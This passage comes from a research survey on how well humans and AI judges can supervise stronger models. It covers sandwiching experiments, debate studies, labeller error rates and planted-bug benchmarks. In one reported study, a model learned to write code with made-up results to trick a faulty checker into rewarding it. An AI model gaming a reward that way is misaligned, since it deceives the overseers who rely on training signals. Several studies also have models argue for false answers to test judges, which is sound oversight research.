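Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants could chat freely with a language model that was often wrong. The results for each task cover four people, who answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

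| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of the four, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The benchmark's creators guessed the expert score for the exam questions, and the expert score for reading comes from people who had no time limit. If both scores are accurate, individuals using the model closed roughly 40% of the gap between the model's best result and the experts' scores.

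Participants said that on the exam questions, they asked for separate facts before asking for an answer, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. On the stories, they said they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text.

Bowman and colleagues simplified Cotra's design in two ways. They used answer keys instead of experts, which matters little for multiple-choice questions if the keys are good. More seriously, they showed participants the correct answer after each question. Participants don't seem to have learned much from this, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves. But they never had to judge whether their method was working, and they might have judged badly. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the combined vote had 99% confidence, the highest possible, yet only 81% of those answers were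 right.

The researchers also left out two participants, one from each task, who scored 84% and 89% without the model. These scores were far above the model's own, so the two did not count as non-experts. That is a fair reason, but excluding them also removes the people the model was least likely to help.

### Checking the model or deferring to it

A person and a model can together beat either one alone even if the person never checks the model's work, because the person can answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of this when they reanalysed the exam data from the first test. Participants sent the model an average of 5.6 messages on questions they got wrong and 4.5 on those they got right. A repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern. If cross-examination had produced the gains,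 one might expect longer conversations to go with better answers.

This is weak evidence by itself, because people probably ask more about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway.

A rough calculation makes a stronger case. Suppose the participants either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must have known about 43% of the answers, because guessing would get them a quarter of the other 57%. Now suppose they answered that 43% themselves and copied the model on the rest. With a simple prompt the model was right 57.2% of the time, so they would have scored:

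0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

They actually scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since people often half-know an answer, and the model may have been weaker on the questions people didn't know. Still, deference alone could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. On the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, but participants reached 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on the stories. Looking up quotations may have given people a real way to check the model.

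The distinction matters because a person who answers the questions they can and defers to the model on the rest can outscore the model only while they can answer some questions that it can't. Once the model can answer all of those too, the person and the model get the same score.

### Two studies with less familiar questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own, on subjects that participants were unlikely to know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers.

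In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, once before and once after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it.

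Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model's original answers were 75% right. People caught some of its errors and ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong, though in 20 of those 72 conversations the model had switched to the correct answer without being pressed on a contradiction. They also ended up wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 questions it had got right, which more than cancelled the gain.

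Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, but the people who read both were better at resisting the model's wrong answers, which is the purpose of such a procedure. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the result needs repeating.

Participants in the second study had web access and far more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants recorded a first impression, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and recorded their view again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools and gave a final answer. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. Specialists verified the answers, which makes this study closer to Cotra's design than the first.

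GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. The list may have been too weak to help, since specialists thought only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study. This group is too small for a firm conclusion, especially as the researchers recruited it separately, but the results show no sign that GPT-4's answers helped.

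Researching the questions also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer, offered to the last 39 participants, did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias. They think participants found support for part of GPT-4's argument and took it as support for the conclusion. Online sources may also have contributed, because some may support the same plausible errors that GPT-4 makes. Separating the two explanations would require a larger group who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

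### Debate with human judges

In the second study, participants saw an argument for only one answer. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, on the theory that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and consultancy on 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as US policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three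 turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy sessions, one copy argued for a statement the researchers had assigned it, and the participant could ask it questions.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made no significant difference: accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while participants became more confident.

The result for debate is less impressive than the 16-point rise suggests. The 507 participants were split across five conditions and, judging by the percentages, only about 92 were in the debate group. That group also started below 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would have raised its score to about 50%. With so few people, the final score of 57.6% could also be due to luck.

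Another condition provides more support. About 127 people read a debate before discussing it in small groups, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. That rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but the two groups together were right about 61% of the time, which is unlikely to be chance. The discussion did not raise accuracy further. Confidence was also more informative here than in the first sandwiching test. Participants who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time.

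No subject experts checked the statements, so this experiment lacks the top layer of the sandwich.

Weaker AI judges gained little from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could correct few of their mistakes and could lead them to abandon correct answers. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start from either a true or a false belief about each topic. Under those instructions, debate significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not that of the other three commercial models.

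### Debate with a weaker model as the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a form of debate that is closer to ordinary AI labelling. A strong model solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic reads the solution and argues that it is right or wrong, depending on its own assessment. A weaker model, the judge, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy baseline, the strong model defends its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles, so test cases or a stored solution could take the experts' place.

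Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, which penalises a judge that approves nearly everything. For correct solutions, F1 combines the share of the judge's approvals that are right with the share of correct solutions it approves. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%.

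The table shows how much debate added to the judge's macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, to see how often it had checked the solution for itself:

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked for itself: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
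| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% / 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. For instance, if the critic said a program would fail on a particular input, the judge could work through that input. In the last two pairings, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic said.

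Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The three successful pairings also contained the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the difference. The gain also depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.

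Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This kind of improvement is useful if the labels will serve as rewards in training. Later rounds of argument changed almost nothing, so a single critique gives nearly all the benefit with less computation. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain from critiques.

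### Choices that decide the result

Tests of debate have reached different conclusions partly because researchers give debaters an advantage over the judge in different ways. Several experiments hid a text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. Carro and colleagues recount that debate beat consultancy in that setting, but that when Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text in 2024, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

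A judge who lacks only a text can use a quotation from it once someone supplies one, but a judge who lacks the relevant skill may not be able to use the evidence even when all of it is visible. Someone who knows no chemistry, for example, can read every step of a proposed reaction and still not know whether it would work. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, therefore call hidden information a poor substitute for a gap in ability. The timed reading task in the first sandwiching test has the same weakness. The participants could read well and lacked only time, so their success is weak evidence about tasks that require specialist skill, such as surgery.

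The choice of consultancy baseline matters just as much. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it picks its own answer. A judge who always believes it is also right 80% of the time. If researchers instead assign the model a side at random, that judge is right only 50% of the time. A debate that brings the judge to 70% accuracy would score 20 points above consultancy with random sides, but 10 points below consultancy where the model picks its answer.

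Carro and colleagues assigned the sides, while Elasky and colleagues let the consultant argue for its own answer, as did Recchia and colleagues in their second study. Assigning sides imitates a model that is trying to mislead the judge, but it reveals little about the labels a developer would get from a model that is usually honest. It may also be too easy a test of deception, because models that developers train to be truthful may argue poorly for something false.

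Any procedure should therefore have to beat simple deference, which means accepting the model's answer every time. The procedure in the first sandwiching test did, but those in both of Recchia's studies did not. Carro and colleagues do not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have been right if asked directly, but GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before it saw any debate. A participant who copied GPT-5.2 would have done far better than the 57.6% that people reached after debate. The experiment is still evidence that debate can move people towards the truth, but debate was a poor way to label those statements.

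In the study by Elasky and colleagues, debate beat a consultant arguing for its own answer. But in the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so using the critic's verdict as the label would have worked about as well. A separate judge is worth having if the critic might lie, but all the critics in this study argued for what they believed.

Jiang and colleagues propose an alternative to debate that relies even more on the judge deferring to the models. Two models that start with different answers look for the exact point on which they disagree, and either may switch sides. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. However, the method works mainly by getting the models to agree, after which the judge is expected to accept their answer. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the models usually reach agreement, the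 judge's ability hardly affects the result. They also assume that the models are honest. The gain is therefore better evidence that strong models can reach agreement than that a weak judge can supervise them.

### The people at the top

Sandwiching depends on the experts being right. If the model shares a misconception with the experts, non-experts who trust the model will be marked correct for repeating it. The test also needs questions with right answers. Non-experts who come to agree with a panel of philosophers about how much income to give to charity may only have adopted the panel's values.

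In sandwiching, experts test a labelling procedure on questions they can answer, so that others can use it on questions the experts can't. Similarly, a shopkeeper can test a scale with known weights and then use it on goods whose weight nobody knows. Only the procedure is meant to carry over to the questions experts can't answer. It may not work there even if it passes the test, but if it fails, there is no reason to trust it anywhere else.

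That reply holds only if the procedure's success doesn't depend on something that will be missing later. If the participants in the first test did well because they knew some answers that the model didn't, their advantage will shrink as models learn more. The gains from debate in Elasky's study should last longer, because the judge doesn't need to know more than the critic. But the critic must be better than the judge at spotting errors, and the researchers could only confirm this because they already had the right answers.

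## Measuring the labeller's errors and the uncertainty of the result

Once researchers have a reference standard they trust, they can count the labeller's mistakes. It pays to count two kinds separately, because passing a wrong output and failing a right one have different consequences. Suppose a labeller marks 400 outputs, of which 300 are right and 100 are wrong:

| | Labeller passes | Labeller fails | Total |
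|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that the labeller passes, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false-reject rate is the share of right outputs that it fails, here 30 of 300, or 10%. The labeller's accuracy is 350 of 400, or 87.5%.

Many papers call these the false-positive and false-negative rates, but the names swap if a "positive" means a failure, as it does in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026). The false-accept rate is also easy to confuse with the share of passes that are wrong, which is 20 of 290, or 7%. That share depends heavily on how often the model is right. If a weaker model got only 100 of 400 outputs right, the same labeller would pass 90 right outputs and 60 wrong ones, so 40% of its passes would be wrong.

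A single accuracy figure doesn't show either rate. A labeller that passed all 300 right outputs and 50 of the wrong ones would also be 87.5% accurate, but its false-accept rate would be 50%. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, found two labellers with similar overall agreement but different errors. DeepSeek agreed with a human marker on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude Sonnet 5 on 90.0%. DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the marker accepted, while Claude tended to do the reverse. The researchers used DeepSeek, partly because they preferred understating their results to overstating them.

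### Labellers that accept too much

Accuracy is most misleading when wrong outputs are rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Human experts had marked the feedback from six of the models. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness".

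Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a program that passed everything would have been 92.5% accurate. A judge that passed 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid feedback would be slightly less accurate, at about 91%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so its accuracy was about 82%, and anyone choosing a judge by accuracy would have rejected it.

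Letting the models vote did not help much. A majority vote of the 14 models caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9% while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. Extra judges add little when they miss the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were worth about two independent votes.

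*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is meant to be grammatical. Models chose the grammatical sentence in each pair, and their choices matched the majority of human judges on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than those of a panel of five people. But the models found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, which made up 5.5% of the set, while one person working alone found 47%.

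AI labellers are usually too lenient, but some are too strict, so it isn't safe to assume which way a labeller errs. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on whether cited web pages were relevant to a claim and supported it. All eight were too strict about relevance, passing 42.9% to 72.0% of the citations when 79.3% deserved to pass. On factual support, they rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support the claim, but caught at least about 86% of the claims that the researchers had deliberately made false. The exact rates may not carry over to other settings, because the test used a single long document and six models drafted the reference labels before a person reviewed them.

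### Why false acceptances usually do more harm in training

Training helps only if right outputs earn the reward more often than wrong ones. The labeller in the first table rewards 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, a gap of 70 points. If its errors are random, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey, they multiply the training signal by this gap:

gap = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

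The model learns nothing when the gap is zero, and it learns to give wrong answers when the gap is negative. By this formula, the two kinds of error do equal damage, but experiments suggest that false acceptances are slightly worse even when errors are random. In one coding experiment in the survey, models trained with a gap of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Training without errors gave a score of 20.8.

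The difference between false acceptances and false rejections is much larger when the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. Training rewards accepted answers, so the model learns to avoid false rejections and produce more false acceptances. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding faults to an otherwise perfect checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker rejected right answers in one common format, the model switched to another format and ended up about as accurate as with the perfect checker. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "python", the model learned to write code with made-up results, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for normal training.

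The false-accept rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. Training could collapse even when that rate was very low, because the model learned to produce the outputs that triggered the fault. A low rate on a validation set is therefore only weak evidence that training will go well, and researchers should keep measuring the rate on the model's outputs during training.

False acceptances do not always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained coding models on real test suites that accepted some wrong programs. The models still improved, and the share of rewards that went to wrong programs stayed flat. False rejections can also harm training if they are concentrated in the hardest problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest, which would remove about half the reward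 for solving the hardest problems.

### Sampling error

A validation set is only a sample, so a labeller's score on it will differ somewhat from its true accuracy. If the items are independent, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

where a is the accuracy and n the number of items. At 80% accuracy, 100 items leave a margin of about 8 points either way and 400 items leave about 4, so halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

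The chance of a wrong decision depends on how close the labeller is to the required standard. Suppose a developer will accept any labeller that scores at least 80%, and tests one whose true accuracy is 75%:

| Items | Margin at 80% accuracy | Chance that the 75% labeller passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 26% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 15% |
| 200 | ±6 points | 6% |
| 400 | ±4 points | 1% |

Published advice often allows smaller samples than this table does. Omar and colleagues found that around 100 items are often enough for their test of whether a labeller can replace a human annotator. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) reports that a fairly small number of annotations was enough to tell its labellers apart. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, which would leave a margin of error of 14 points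 at 80% accuracy. Small samples are enough to detect large differences, but detecting that a labeller is five points below the standard takes several hundred items.

The error rates are less certain than the accuracy, because each depends on only part of the sample. *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write bug-finding programs, compared a labeller with the majority of three annotators. In one set of 100 judgements, both accepted 76 and both rejected 19, so they agreed on 95%. The labeller accepted 3 of the 22 items that the annotators rejected, a false-accept rate of 14%. With so few rejected items, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 33%.

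Sampling more of the items that are likely to be wrong makes the estimated false-accept rate more precise. *Damage Predicts Recovery* used disagreement between two labellers to find such items among 3,000 responses. An author then marked all 252 disagreements and a random 252 of the agreements. Each sampled agreement stood for about 11 responses, so the researchers weighted the agreements accordingly to keep the disagreements from counting far too much.

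Several responses to the same question also give less information than the same number of responses to different questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight responses to one question had a correlation of 0.53. With that correlation, 400 marks on 50 questions give about as much information as 85 independent marks, and the margin of error at 80% accuracy is nearly 9 percentage points instead of 4.

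A larger sample does not reduce bias. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measured how many verdicts were needed to identify the preferred system reliably in 23 pairs of AI systems where people had a clear preference. Twenty-five human votes were enough for most pairs, and 100 were enough for all of them. Twenty-five verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 were enough for 22 of the pairs. But Claude Opus 5.5 failed to match the human preference reliably on 8 pairs at any sample size tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16. For many of those pairs, more verdicts would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

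### Correcting a measured pass rate

If researchers know a labeller's two error rates, they can correct the pass rate it reports. Suppose it passes 90% of right outputs and fails 80% of wrong ones, and it passes 55% of a new model's outputs. Let t be the share of outputs that are really right. The labeller's passes consist of 90% of the right outputs and 20% of the wrong ones:

0.55 = 0.90t + 0.20(1 − t)

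Solving for t gives

t = (0.55 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.70 = 50%

To check the result, suppose 50 of 100 outputs are right. The labeller passes 45 of those and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, for a total of 55. Epidemiologists call this way of correcting the pass rate the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The labeller's bias depends on the accuracy of the model it marks. It adds 5 points to the score of a model that is right 50% of the time, but subtracts 7 from the score of one that is right 90% of the time, because the more accurate model has few wrong outputs to accept by mistake and many right ones to reject. It also makes models look more alike, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.

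The correction undoes this but magnifies any error in the inputs. Dividing by 0.70 turns a one-point error in the observed pass rate into 1.4 points. For a judge like those in Jain's study, which pass 96% of valid outputs and catch 25% of invalid ones, the divisor is only 0.21, and a one-point error becomes nearly five points. The judge's error rates are also uncertain. If the 80% was estimated from 100 wrong outputs, its margin of error is plus or minus 8 points, and that alone means the corrected 50% could be anywhere from 44% to 55%.

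A bigger danger is using error rates measured on a different model's outputs. Better models tend to make more convincing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Suppose such a checker passes 90% of right answers and the strong model is right half the time. The checker will then pass 86.5% of the strong model's answers. Correcting that figure with the 68% measured on the weak model gives 94%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure.

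A judge's error rates sometimes carry over from one model to another. Jain and colleagues assumed that each judge had the same error rates for every model whose feedback it judged. Their most elaborate correction, calibrated on five models with human marks, estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. However, all the models did the same task, and the six with human marks had fairly similar scores.

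The problem can even reverse a ranking. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) considers yes-or-no questions scored against a labeller's own answers. Suppose every model correctly answers all the questions that the labeller does, plus some others. Each additional correct answer is to a question the labeller got wrong, so it is marked wrong, and the most accurate model gets the lowest score. No single pair of error rates can correct this, because the labeller's error rates differ from model to model.

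### Combining a few true labels with many AI labels

The safest way to avoid borrowed error rates is to collect some true labels for the model being scored. Suppose a labeller passes 55% of 10,000 outputs. Experts and the labeller then both mark another 200 outputs that the researchers chose at random from the same model. The experts pass 102 (51%) and the labeller passes 112 (56%). The labeller's pass rate on these 200 is 5 points too high, so the researchers subtract 5 points from 55% and estimate that 50% of all outputs are right.

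The AI labels help because they show how typical the small sample was. The labeller passed 56% of the sample but 55% of the large set, so the sample probably had a slightly higher share of correct outputs than the large set, and the experts' 51% should be lowered slightly. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely the labeller's marks follow the truth. With the error rates in this example, the best adjustment is about 0.7 percentage points, which gives 50.3%. If the labeller's marks were unrelated to the truth, the estimate would stay at the experts' 51%.

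This method, called prediction-powered inference, reduces the margin of error here from about 7 points to 5. Without it, the experts would have to mark nearly 390 outputs instead of 200 to get the same margin.

The method avoids bias even when the labeller is inaccurate, as long as humans check a random sample of items. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with labellers that were biased, made highly correlated errors or all failed on the same 8% of items. The estimates remained valid each time because the random human checks revealed the errors, though worse labellers saved fewer human labels. If the experts are wrong, however, the method will reproduce their mistakes. Researchers should also keep the expert labels separate from any they used to improve the labeller's prompt, or the labeller will look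 more accurate than it is.

A poor AI labeller may save almost no human labelling. *The RAT* (2026) added AI labels to 200 human-labelled samples in a test of systems that search for documents before answering. The AI labellers marked many wrong outputs as correct, and the researchers concluded that even large numbers of such labels could not replace a modest amount of human labelling.

The same number of true labels can give a more accurate estimate. Shen and colleagues estimate the model's failure rate and the labeller's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that the true labels make plausible. This can introduce a small bias, but it keeps the estimate from varying widely when there are few true labels. The method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they also grouped items by the labeller's confidence. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting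 Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends using more of the human labels on the kinds of item where the AI's ratings predict human ratings poorly.

### The limit on how many true labels AI can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that when a labeller is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, these methods can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half. A study that would need 400 expert labels without AI would then still need at least 200, even with an unlimited supply of AI labels.

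An example shows why. Take a model that is right on 90 of every 100 outputs and a labeller whose marks are also right 90 times in 100. There are ten wrong outputs to find, and the labeller makes ten mistakes while looking for them. Those mistakes can fall in different places:

| Labeller's ten mistakes | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected | What 200 true labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
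| All false rejections | 10 | 10 | 360 |
| Five of each kind | 5 | 5 | 250 |
| All false acceptances | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Even in the best case, an output the labeller rejects is as likely to be right as wrong. In the worst case, the labeller passes everything and adds no information. More AI labels give a more precise estimate of how often the labeller rejects outputs, but true labels are needed to measure how often those rejections are correct. If the model were almost perfect and the labeller equally accurate, the best case would approach a doubling, which is the limit in the proof.

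The general formula uses ρ, the correlation between the labeller's marks and the true ones. With unlimited AI labels, each true label is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) true labels used alone. The proof shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the labeller is no more accurate than the model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises against using a labeller if ρ² is below 0.2. By this formula, such a labeller would reduce the number of true labels needed by less than a fifth.

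The result holds when the marks are pass or fail, the estimate is unbiased, the researchers choose the outputs for true labelling uniformly at random, and the labeller's marks are right at least half the time. Accuracy here means how often the labeller marks an output correctly, which can differ from how often it could answer the question itself. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the labeller gives probabilities instead of pass or fail marks.

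The experiments used MMLU exam questions and the chat comparisons in MT-Bench. With pass or fail marks, the saving was below half in every case except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MMLU it was often much smaller. Using the probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B increased the saving, but it stayed below half for models of similar or greater ability. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

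The limit is higher when the labeller is better at judging than the model is at the task. If the labeller makes half as many mistakes as the model, the same mathematics gives a maximum saving of three quarters of the true labels. A labeller can be better than the model when checking is much easier than solving, as with a completed sudoku, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised labeller. Choosing more cleverly which outputs experts label can also help, but even then, in the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, AI labels rarely reduced the number of true labels needed by more than half.

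## Finding hard cases whose answers are known by other means

An item can be too hard for the people at hand to judge and still have a known answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an example from OpenAI, in which researchers collected pairs of programs that ChatGPT had written for difficult contest problems. They had run tests on the programs, so they knew which one in each pair passed and which failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running either, and struggled to tell the programs apart on the hardest problems.

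With items like these, researchers can measure a labeller's accuracy even where it exceeds people's. Ordinary answer keys also allow this, but mostly for questions with a short final answer. For other material, a tester can plant errors, use proofs that a program has checked, wait for events to settle the question, or withhold information that reveals the answer.

### Planted errors

To plant an error, someone deliberately puts a flaw into an output. The labeller then has to find it. The tester knows what the flaw is and where, however hard it is for anyone else to spot.

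McAleese and colleagues used planted errors to train and test CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of code. They paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and describe it as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, they asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing each altered program, caught substantially fewer of the bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. The known bugs also made criticisms easier to grade, because raters agreed more often on whether a criticism mentioned a particular bug than on whether it covered all the serious problems.

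Researchers now plant errors in whole scientific papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some errors misreported what a cited paper had found, some were numerical or mathematical, and the rest were general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the results. They ranged from subtle to blatant. Each altered copy contained up to four errors, and the AI reviewers also read an unaltered copy of every paper. The table shows the share of errors that some of the 12 reviewers found in the astrophysics papers:

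| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 11.1% | 57.8% | 45.2% | 35.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |

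Skepthical is the researchers' own system. It combines models from three companies and always fetches the cited papers, which probably explains its lead on citations. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have fetched them too but never did.

The overall figures depend on the mix of error types, which the researchers chose, and nobody knows the mix among natural errors. Claude Code found 61% of the errors when the four types were about equally common. If half of all natural errors were misreported citations and the other three types were equally common, the same detection rates for each type would give about 50% overall.

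Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones of the same general type. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two by having 12 models review code that describes computer hardware. Each of 42 designs had one version with a bug that a language model had made while writing the code, and another with a bug planted by changing a single operator. The models missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud attributes the difference to the fact that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a natural bug sits in code that a model generated to look right.

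Planted errors can also be harder to find than real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tested whether models could find the cause of faults in data systems, and GPT-5 found 43% of the planted causes but 70% of the real ones. The three models in this comparison ranked in the same order on both sets. With so few models and only ten real incidents, this is weak evidence that planted errors can be used to rank labellers even when they give the wrong error rate.

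Making each planted error realistic helps, but it doesn't guarantee a realistic set. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), programmers with more than five years of Python experience could not reliably tell planted bugs from natural ones, but a collection of such bugs could still contain too many of one kind and none of another. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs it had trained on. Researchers can at least avoid the crudest planted bugs. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates its planted bugs for realism from 1 to 5, where 1 means obvious sabotage with made-up comments to justify it. Reporting detection rates for each score would show whether a labeller catches only the obvious sabotage.

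Some planted errors are not clearly errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 in ten psychology papers. The first batch was too easy, so Litvak made harder ones, some by deleting text. The best system found 71 of the final 100, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a public record of the study plan made in advance) and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Litvak reasonably argues that a careful reviewer would ask about unreported measures. But the study itself had not changed, and a reader of the altered paper could not know that the statement had ever been there, so a labeller that called the study sound would not necessarily be wrong.

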